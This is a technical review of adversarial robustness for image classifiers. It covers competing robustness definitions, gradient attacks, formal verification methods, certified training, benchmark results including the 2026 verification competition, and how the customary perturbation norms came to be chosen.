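The strong version exists because training algorithms follow slopes, and a probability has a useful slope while the identity of the highest-ranked label does not. If η is at least 0.5, the strong version implies the ordinary one, since no other label can match a probability above one half. With η = 0.4 this no longer holds, because the true label could have probability 0.41 and a wrong label 0.59.

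Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with γ = εL, because no permitted change is larger than ε. The reverse is false, because a network whose output jumps by a small amount right next to x can satisfy standard robustness but exceeds the Lipschitz limit, which shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x.

Neither pair implies the other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a blurred digit that a network labels 7 with 51% probability. If a small perturbation raises this to 91%, the label stays the same but the output changes a lot, so the perturbation violates only standard robustness. If it instead lowers the probability to 49% and the label becomes 9, the output barely changes, so the perturbation violates only classification robustness. They argue that classification robustness gets both cases wrong and advise against using it where possible. They write that it makes sense only if no class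 boundary passes through the perturbation set.

Their objection is sound for ambiguous images, where the dataset's single label is already doubtful. It is much weaker when the photograph is clear and the change is invisible. A system that acts only on the top label can also behave differently when that label's probability drops from 51% to 49%. In one of their experiments, a small network trained on pictures of clothing met standard robustness on all 200 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but kept the correct label on only 34% of them, because the permitted output change was large enough for labels to flip.

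They also argue that a training penalty for instability should use the network's own answer. Training usually adds this penalty to an ordinary loss for wrong labels. If the penalty also refers to the true label, it penalizes the network for being wrong as well as unstable, and the developer can no longer control the balance between the two. This is a good reason to separate error from instability during training, though it doesn't settle which reference to use in a final test.

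### Around one image or around every input

All the conditions so far are local: they concern the neighbourhood of one image. It is tempting to ask for the same stability everywhere:

∀x, x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then h(x) = h(x′).

If the model's own prediction must stay the same within the radius around every valid input, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet the requirement. We can fade a photograph of a sloth into one of a race car by changing each pixel value linearly. Every image along the way is a valid input because its values stay between 0 and 1. No pixel value changes by more than 1, so with an ℓ∞ radius of two brightness steps (2/255), we can divide the fade into 128 equal stages that each stay within the radius. The label cannot change at any stage, so the sloth and the race car must get the same label. The same argument applies to any two images.

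The argument holds for any connected input space, where a chain of short steps joins every pair of points. It also holds for stored 8-bit images if the radius is at least one brightness step. Requirements that limit how much the output changes, such as standard robustness, avoid the problem because many small changes in the probabilities can add up to a change of label. This is partly why Casadio and colleagues prefer them.

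Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by letting the classifier abstain, which they write as ⊥. They require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label unless at least one gets ⊥. Consider a classifier that calls a single pixel "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" above it. If it abstains from 0.45 to 0.55, every dark input is more than 0.1 from every bright one, so the requirement holds for ε = 0.1. A chain of steps no longer than 0.1 from dark to bright now has to pass through an input where the classifier abstains.

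In a real network the boundary is hard to locate, so Leino and colleagues calculate the extra answer from the scores. For each label i they compute a constant Kᵢ, an upper limit on how much its score can change per unit of pixel change. If label j is in the lead, the score for ⊥ is the largest value of

sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε

over the other labels i. This assumes that the leader falls and its rival rises as far as they can. If the leader still scores more than ⊥, no permitted change can dislodge it.

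The two-pixel classifier from the last section had scores A = 2p + q, B = p + 2q and C = 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, their Lipschitz constants are 3, 3 and 0. On the image (0.6, 0.4), A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.4. At a radius of 0.05, the score for ⊥ is 1.4 + 6 × 0.05 = 1.7, so the classifier abstains, although A is safe up to a radius of 0.1. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that A can fall and B can rise at their maximum rates together, when both scores depend on the same pixels. A refined version bounds the difference A − B = p − q directly. The difference changes by at most 2 per unit of radius, so the score for ⊥ falls to 1.5 and the classifier answers A.

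Applying this rule at half the radius, ε/2, guarantees the global requirement at ε. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the requirement, so it is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues report correct and provably stable answers for 63% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Certifying an existing network over its whole input space is harder. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best earlier algorithms could handle at most several thousand neurons.

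### Accepting some mistakes

Requiring the true label to come first treats every wrong label alike. But if an attack makes a classifier call a leopard a jaguar, the mistake may be tolerable, and a photograph of both animals has no single correct label. Image benchmarks with many similar classes often use top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label has one of the k highest scores. The corresponding robustness requirement is that the true label stay among the top k on every permitted image. This does not guarantee that the true label comes first, and checking it still requires a true label.

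Leino and Fredrikson wanted a version for unlabelled images. Requiring the set of top k labels to stay the same would not need a true label, but it isn't always weaker than the ordinary requirement that the top label stay the same. Suppose leopard, jaguar and cheetah score 10, 6 and 5.5, and a permitted change can move each score by up to 1. Leopard always stays first, but jaguar can fall to 5 while cheetah rises to 6.5, which changes the top two from leopard and jaguar to leopard and cheetah.

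An image meets the relaxed top-K requirement if, for some k up to K, the set of top k labels stays the same under every allowed change. With K = 2, the classifier can guarantee either that its top label stays "leopard" or that its top two labels stay "leopard" and "jaguar", in either order. The formula is slightly weaker than this description because it lets k differ from one changed image to another. Suppose the original order is leopard, jaguar, cheetah. One change gives leopard, cheetah, jaguar, which preserves the top label but not the top pair. Another gives jaguar, leopard, cheetah, which preserves the top pair but not the top label. The formula holds, although no single k works for both changes. The proof method uses the same k for all changes, so it establishes the stronger version.

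In return, the user no longer gets a single answer, and the definition allows unhelpful pairs such as "tree or car". Leino and Fredrikson's second proposal, affinity robustness, therefore permits only groups that the user has listed in advance, such as the 20 families of five classes that CIFAR-100 already defines. An attacker can still change the answer within a permitted group.

Qin and colleagues give each mistake a cost instead. They take distances between the CIFAR-10 labels from WordNet, a database of word meanings, multiply each distance by the probability of that label, and require the total to stay low:

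Σⱼ d(t, j) × pⱼ(x′) ≤ 0.23 for every x′ in S(x).

The distance from cat to dog is 0.13, and from cat to truck it is 0.28. Any two animals are at most 0.22 apart, as are any two vehicles, while every animal is at least 0.26 from every vehicle. The totals for a photograph of a cat are as follows.

| Probabilities on the changed image | Expected distance | Within 0.23? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 0.9, cat 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.117 | Yes |
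| Truck 0.9, cat 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252 | No |
| Truck 0.8, cat 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 | Yes |

The requirement is meant to produce the first two results. The third is a weakness. Because the limit applies to an average, a classifier can assign 80% probability to "truck" for an image of a cat and still pass. The distances are also questionable. The WordNet distance between automobile and truck is 0.00, so the requirement does not penalize confusing them. Qin and colleagues proved the requirement for 93.5% of test images on one network. The same network provably kept its label at a radius of 8/255 on only 24.61%. The two figures are not directly comparable because they give no radius for the first.

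Another way to weaken the requirement is to tolerate rare failures. If x′ is a random member of the perturbation set, the condition becomes

Pr[h(x′) = t] ≥ 1 − τ,

where τ is the permitted failure rate. Sampling makes this cheap to test. If 1,000 random versions all get the right label, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Casadio and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of random samples on which a property holds. They found values of 100% for standard robustness and above 98% for strong classification robustness, which they call deceptively high. On smaller networks with ordinary training, a verifier could prove that the label was stable for at most 1.5% of test images.

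A probabilistic requirement suits random disturbances such as sensor noise. It gives little protection against an attacker, who searches for failures instead of sampling at random. Even a small image has so many permitted versions that a failure rate of 0.3% leaves an enormous number of adversarial examples.

### Do single images cover too little?

All these requirements except the global one start from individual images, and Geng and colleagues object that this leaves the output unspecified for nearly all inputs. The volumes involved support their objection. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the largest in the 2021 verification competition, gives a box with sides of at most 0.1. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, this box fills at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, and the boxes around all 60,000 training images together fill less than 10⁻⁷⁷⁹.

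Volume alone exaggerates the problem, because almost all of the input space is meaningless noise. Better evidence is that no two MNIST images of the same digit lie within 0.05 of each other, so a box of that radius around one image contains no other image of that digit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) stresses that robustness covers inputs outside the dataset, which is why a network cannot learn it from data alone. The requirement does extend beyond the dataset, but only to inputs very close to the images in it.

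The gap matters less once a classifier is in use, because an operator can check whether the model's prediction for each new image stays the same under imperceptible changes. Leino and colleagues' classifier does this and abstains when the check fails. Passing the check shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

Geng and colleagues propose defining the region through the network's own neurons. In the networks they study, each neuron adds up its inputs. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on and counts as active. Otherwise it outputs zero and counts as inactive. To find a digit's activation pattern, their program runs all the digit's training images through the network and lists the neurons that are active for at least 99% of them and those that are inactive for at least 99%. The other neurons may be in either state. In a toy network with six neurons, eight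 of ten training points in a class produced on, off, off, on, off, on. The other two differed only in the second neuron, so the pattern fixes five neurons and leaves the second free.

A verifier then checks that every input with the pattern for label ℓ gets that label:

∀x with pattern ℓ, ∀j ≠ ℓ: s_ℓ(x) > sⱼ(x).

This requirement has no original image and no radius. The verifier proved it over the whole input space for the digit 1, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, or 84%, and no images of other digits. The paper's headline figure of 84% of MNIST comes from this result, so it describes only one digit. Patterns for the other digits matched between 71% and 82% of their test images, but the paper reports no proof over the whole input space for them.

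The pattern depends heavily on the 99% threshold. At 90%, it matches only 126 of the 1,135 test images. At 100%, fewer neurons qualify, so the pattern is looser and matches 1,124. It is then too loose to prove much, because even within a box of radius 0.2 around one image, the verifier could rule out only two wrong labels.

Geng and colleagues also combine patterns with ordinary boxes. For seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples, they required the correct label only on inputs that were in the box and had the pattern. All seven passed at a radius of 0.05, and six passed at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, three of seven images passed at 0.12, ten times the original radius, with the threshold lowered to 90%. The CIFAR-10 test checked only one wrong label per image. The networks did not become more robust in either case. The adversarial examples are still in the boxes, but the requirement no longer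 covers them because they lack the pattern.

An attacker has no reason to stay within the pattern, and the pattern depends on the network being tested. Suppose every training image of a 1 had a small mark in one corner and the network had learned to detect the mark. The pattern would include the neurons that detect it, and a verifier might then prove that the network classifies every image with the pattern as a 1, including a 7 with the same mark. Geng and colleagues call their verified pattern a candidate definition of the digit 1, but it is derived from the network and may not match what people mean by a 1. Retraining the network changes the pattern, and two networks with different patterns are tested against different requirements. A pixel box is tiny, but its boundaries are the same for every classifier, and people can look at the images inside it.

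## How is the requirement checked, and how far do classifiers meet it?

Nobody can check the requirement by trying every permitted image. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets each pixel value move up to eight steps either way. A value at least eight steps from both ends of the brightness range therefore has 17 possible settings. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it can have 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions.

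Researchers search for a counterexample or try to prove that none exists. Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, which is the share of test images with a proof, and at most the attacked accuracy, which is the share for which the search finds no counterexample. Attacked accuracy can be too high because the search can miss counterexamples.

### Searching for a counterexample

Most searches follow the slope of the loss, which grows as the true label loses probability. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual method, projected gradient descent. It starts from a random permitted change δ and repeats one step:

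δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(g), −ε, ε).

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and sign(g) is the sign of that slope, +1 or −1. Every value moves by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. The clip function then limits each value's total change to ε, and the attacker keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier's scores are A = 2p + q, B = p + 2q and C = 1. With a radius of 0.12, a step of 0.05 and no random start, the attack begins at the image (0.6, 0.4). The loss rises when p falls and when q rises, so each step lowers p and raises q by 0.05. The first step reaches (0.55, 0.45) and the second reaches (0.50, 0.50), where A and B tie. A third step would reach (0.45, 0.55), but clipping brings it back to (0.48, 0.52), where B leads by 0.04. At a radius of 0.05, the same attack stops at (0.55, 0.45) with A still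 0.1 ahead.

That failed attack happened to reach the worst permitted image, so the requirement does hold. In a deep network, an attack can fail even when a counterexample is nearby. Suppose an image has a single pixel with value p = 0.6. The true label always scores 0.5. A wrong label scores 0 up to a pixel value of 0.64 and 100 × (p − 0.64) above it. At a radius of 0.05, the pixel can reach 0.65, where the wrong label wins with a score of 1. The slope is zero below 0.64, so an attack that starts there never moves. Only one random start in ten lands above 0.64, so ten random starts still have a 35% chance of missing the counterexample.

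Attackers therefore restart many times. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark whose designers screened CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. Attackers also combine methods. AutoAttack, the suite behind the public leaderboard RobustBench, runs four attacks, including modified versions of projected gradient descent and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the resulting accuracy is usually about one percentage point lower than under a single 40-step gradient attack, which takes much less compute.

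Even if a strong suite of attacks finds no counterexample for an image, one may still exist. Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defences that looked successful until other researchers designed attacks for them. Their own exact method found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack did, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a test set with planted counterexamples that gradient attacks have difficulty finding. Every problem in the 2025 set contained one, so a verifier that reported a proof of robustness almost certainly had a bug.

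### Turning a network into inequalities

A proof has to cover every permitted image. Tjeng and colleagues write the network as a list of linear inequalities, add the condition that a wrong label scores higher than the true one, and use an optimisation solver to check whether any permitted image satisfies them all.

The pixel limits and the weighted sums inside the network are already linear. The difficulty lies in the neurons that output their total z when it is positive and 0 otherwise, which researchers call rectified linear units, or ReLUs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, describe the output y exactly:

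y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, and since y is also at least z, the output y equals z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so the output is 0 and z cannot be positive. This kind of problem is called a mixed-integer program because some variables must be whole numbers.

Many units need no switch because their total keeps the same sign for every allowed change to the image. Suppose a unit computes p − q on the two-pixel image. At a radius of 0.05, its total lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so it is always active and y = z. At a radius of 0.12, the total lies between −0.04 and 0.44, so the solver has to consider both the active and inactive cases. With 30 such units, there are 2³⁰ combinations of switches, more than a billion. A larger radius therefore makes a proof harder to find as well as less likely to exist.

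In practice, a solver can often discard most combinations without trying them. On one MNIST network, trained to make proofs easier, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and the solver explored no branches for the median image. This speed depended on good values of l and u. When the team calculated them without using the limit on the perturbation, the average time rose to 58 seconds, with about 650 branches. With all their shortcuts, the method could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

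### Bounding the scores

The quickest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic. The program computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. To get the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest input where the weight is positive and the highest input where the weight is negative. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative bound with 0. If the true label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, these bounds alone prove that the requirement is met.

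For the two-pixel image at a radius of 0.05, p lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and q between 0.35 and 0.45.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2p + q | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| B = p + 2q | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A − B = p − q | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The separate bounds prove that A beats C but not that A beats B, because A's lowest score of 1.45 is below B's highest score of 1.55. Bounding the difference between A's and B's scores directly, as Leino and colleagues' refined rule does, cancels much of the change in the two scores. This shows that A leads B by at least 0.1, which completes the proof. Separate bounds would prove the requirement only at radii below about 0.033, a third of the true threshold.

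Interval arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to prove a requirement that holds, because it includes combinations of scores that no image can produce. Letting the switch a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one, which is much faster to solve but also incomplete, because it describes each undecided unit more loosely. For the unit with limits −0.04 and 0.44, it permits an output of up to 0.037 when the total is 0, although the real output would be 0.

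For every image, a complete verifier, such as Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer programming solver, eventually either proves that the requirement holds or finds a counterexample. With a time limit, it too leaves some images undecided.

### Why complete proofs can take so long

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Given the switch settings for a counterexample, a computer can check them quickly, because only linear inequalities remain. Finding the settings is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of short logical conditions all hold. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem quickly.

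*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Edoardo Manino built by turning 100 random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one input per variable. Half of each network evaluates the formula, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The formulas have at most 100 variables, and the verifier Vibecheck solved all 100 problems in the 2026 competition, so the worst case need not arise at that size.

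The most successful verifiers combine fast bounds with exact case distinctions. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, bounds neurons by linear functions instead of fixed numbers. This preserves cancellations such as p − q. When the bound is too loose, the program picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive. Each case has tighter bounds than the whole. The program repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

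Designers can also build a network so that a proof takes very little computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks that limit how fast their outputs can change, the idea behind Leino and colleagues' abstaining classifier. If the outputs are known to change by at most K per unit of pixel change, running the network once is enough for a certificate.

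Finding a K small enough to be useful is difficult. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K, but often a very large one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, but each layer has a limit of 2, so the product is 4. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) addresses this by using only orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the ℓ2 length of every change, so the product stays at 1. The method is still incomplete, because the margin may change more slowly than K allows.

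A guarantee proved in exact arithmetic can also fail on a computer that rounds, and the effect of rounding depends on the order of operations. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs that run the same network's operations in different orders can therefore rank two nearly equal scores differently.

This has caused trouble in the competition, where in earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits. In principle, a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026 the altered input must obey the limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the classifier's outputs with a fixed reference program. If a counterexample works only when they allow an error of 0.0001 in those outputs, the tool that found it keeps its points, but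 the organisers do not penalise a tool that reported a proof. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, their reference program also rounds, so the rule makes results in borderline cases reproducible but does not establish whether they are correct.

### Proofs from noise

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees without analysing the network's interior. To classify an image, the program makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the leading label has probability p₁ under this noise and every other label has at most p₂. The vote then has the same winner on every image within an ℓ2 radius of

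R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the image moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. If a classifier gives the leading label 90% of the original cloud, the label loses votes fastest when the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. That boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 0.64. A move of 0.32 towards it leaves the label with 74% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 leaves it with 50%, tied with its rival.

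No one can calculate p₁ exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. Taking p₂ as 1 − p₁ gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.60. The guarantee is statistical because the procedure can overstate p₁, in this example with a probability of at most one in a thousand for a given image. Hu and colleagues contrast this with the deterministic certificates of networks like theirs.

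The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the underlying classifier, which has to recognise images under heavy noise. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers all changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value, but not all those of up to 8/255, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

### Training for the requirement

Developers can build the requirement into training. Instead of lowering the loss on each training image, they lower the highest loss on any of its permitted versions. If L is the loss and θ the network's weights, the objective is

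minimise over θ: the average over training images of max L(x′, t; θ), for x′ in S(x).

Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would require it for every image at every step, so developers estimate it. Adversarial training runs a short attack and uses the loss on the image it finds, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified training uses bounds on the classifier's scores to compute an upper bound.

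In the two-pixel example with a radius of 0.05, the loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. It is 0.86 for the original image and 0.91 for the attacked image (0.55, 0.45), which is the true maximum in this case. Interval bounds give a loss of 1.01 because they allow A to score 1.45 while B scores 1.55. Certified training would penalise the classifier for that impossible combination, so it favours networks with tight bounds, which may not be the most accurate networks. Adversarial training avoids this problem but can leave counterexamples that its short attack does not find.

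However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps per image. By their estimate, each training step then takes nine times as much computation as usual. Their best network also learned from 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They used a loss that balances performance on attacked and unchanged images, since training only for one can harm the other.

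### How many images pass

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest, so attacked and certified accuracy were both 95.62%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 98.53% at the same radius and 93.98% at 0.3.

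Small colour photographs are much harder. In 2024 the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues correctly labelled 93.68% of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, up from the previous best of 71.07%. The attack made the network mislabel about a fifth of the images it had labelled correctly, although some of the altered images no longer fit their labels for people either.

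The table compares this result with certified accuracies from 2026.

| Dataset | Limit | Unchanged images | Changed images | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Attack | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Proof | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Proof | Ladner and colleagues |
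| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof | Hu and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Proof | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof | Hu and colleagues |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The ℓ2 radii in the table are small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by one brightness step each, while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows all of them to change by up to eight steps.

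At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the attacked accuracy is about twice the certified accuracy, mainly because the certified networks make many more mistakes. The one in the table mislabels 46% of the original images. Loose proofs explain little of the gap. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN left only 1.3% of the test images undecided for two similar CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification at this radius. The 2024 network is far more accurate, but its 73.71% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

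Undecided images matter more at smaller radii. At a radius of 2/255, Ladner and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, giving α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

| Network, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

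The wide network has lower certified accuracy but could still be the more robust of the two, because which network scores higher depends on the verifier's time limit.

Small improvements in certified accuracy may also be unreliable. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares two ways of choosing settings for training methods based on interval bounds, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Settings chosen by their results on the test set almost always looked better than settings chosen on separate validation images, and the paper concludes that earlier published results are substantially inflated. At this radius, the 35.84% in the table is 0.35 points above the better of the two networks in Ladner and colleagues' report. With 10,000 test images, chance alone produces differences of that size.

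The gains from larger networks are easier to see on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 14.2% for an earlier network of the same general kind to 21.1% with a billion parameters and 22.4% with two billion. They trained a separate network for each radius, so the two ImageNet results in the table come from different classifiers. On CIFAR-10, extra synthetic training images raised the certified accuracy of one of their networks from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and a network twice as large reached the 81.7% shown in the table.

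### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition scores the verifiers rather than the classifiers. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, in areas including image classification, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that every benchmark counted equally.

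| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |

Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. NeuralSAT had come second in 2025.

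Some older problems have become easy. The aircraft benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 186 problems on small networks with five inputs. When researchers first tried them, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The high shares of solved problems don't measure how robust image classifiers are, because finding a counterexample counts as a solution and the benchmark designers choose the problems. A harder benchmark uses the six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, with ℓ∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 33.

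Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting it into cases. On these 60 problems, it found 11 counterexamples, as many as the best tool, α,β-CROWN. It proved the property for none of the others, while α,β-CROWN used more computation to prove it for 27.

Verifiers can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from another established tool, nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but users usually have to take a reported proof on trust. In the long term, the organisers aim to require every verifier to output its proof.

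## Does a limit on pixel changes capture what people cannot see?

The attacks and proofs described so far all work within a numerical limit, such as an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A verifier cannot determine whether a person could tell the permitted images from the original, because that depends on human eyesight. Studies with human observers suggest that changes of 8/255 are hard to see but not invisible, and that two changes of the same size can differ greatly in visibility.

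### Where the customary limits came from

An attack may adjust an image hundreds of times, so having a person inspect every step is impractical, but a program can check a norm limit immediately. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits are also convex, meaning that if two changed images are within the limit, so is every blend of the two. When an attack steps outside a convex limit, the program can return to the single closest permitted image. Under ℓ∞ it clips each value, and under ℓ2 it shrinks the whole change. A limit on the number of changed values is not convex. If only one value may change, an image that changes the first value and another that changes the second are both permitted, but an equal blend of them changes both values and exceeds the limit.

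Habit also influenced the choice of norms. Carlini and Wagner chose their three because most earlier work had used one of them, and because a defence they wanted to break claimed security under two.

A specification that uses a norm must also set a radius. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) say the radius should mark out a region in which a human observer would give every image the same label. They also compare how three papers, including their own, chose the radius.

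| Paper | Norm | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | ℓ2, corrected for image size | None stated, though values up to about 0.1 seem to have counted as small |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | ℓ∞ | The precision of a pixel (1/255) in theory, much more for MNIST in practice |
| Fawzi and colleagues | ℓ2 | One-tenth of the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class |

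None of these rules involves a measurement of human vision. Fawzi and colleagues describe all three as proxies for what researchers want to capture, perceptibility and change of class. The MNIST radii were never meant to keep changes invisible. The digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them through a lot of grey. At the common MNIST radius of 0.3, a black background can brighten by 76 of the 255 steps, which anyone would notice.

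The choice between norms was no more systematic. Fawzi and colleagues discuss an argument by Goodfellow that an ℓ2 limit of 3.96 on MNIST is wide enough to contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, while an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1414 seems to prevent such changes. The second limit is the first divided by 28, the square root of the number of pixels. The ℓ2 region therefore contains the whole ℓ∞ region and a vast number of other images, so the comparison was bound to favour ℓ∞. Fawzi and colleagues propose comparing regions of equal volume instead, which would raise the ℓ∞ limit to about 0.3. They still expected ℓ∞ to suit MNIST better, but constructed a set of grey images for which ℓ2 works better, and concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

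For CIFAR-10, 8/255 became the standard through repeated use. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) calls it the well-established value for an "imperceivable" attack, citing two earlier papers on attacking classifiers rather than a study of observers. However, the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses an image at 8/255 to show participants what "highly perturbed" looks like.

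### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers use the word for several properties, and each needs a different test.

| Property | Question for the observer | Is the original on view? |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | Which of these two images is the altered one? | Yes |
| Hard to notice | Does anything in this image look altered? | No |
| Unsuspicious | Could this be an ordinary image? | No |
| Label-preserving | What does this image show? | No |

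Suppose someone trims a narrow strip from one side of a sloth photograph. People can easily detect the trim by comparing the photograph with the original, but it is almost impossible to notice otherwise. Coarse grain is easy to notice but may not arouse suspicion, because cheap cameras produce it too. A bright green stripe across the picture is suspicious, but the picture still shows a sloth.

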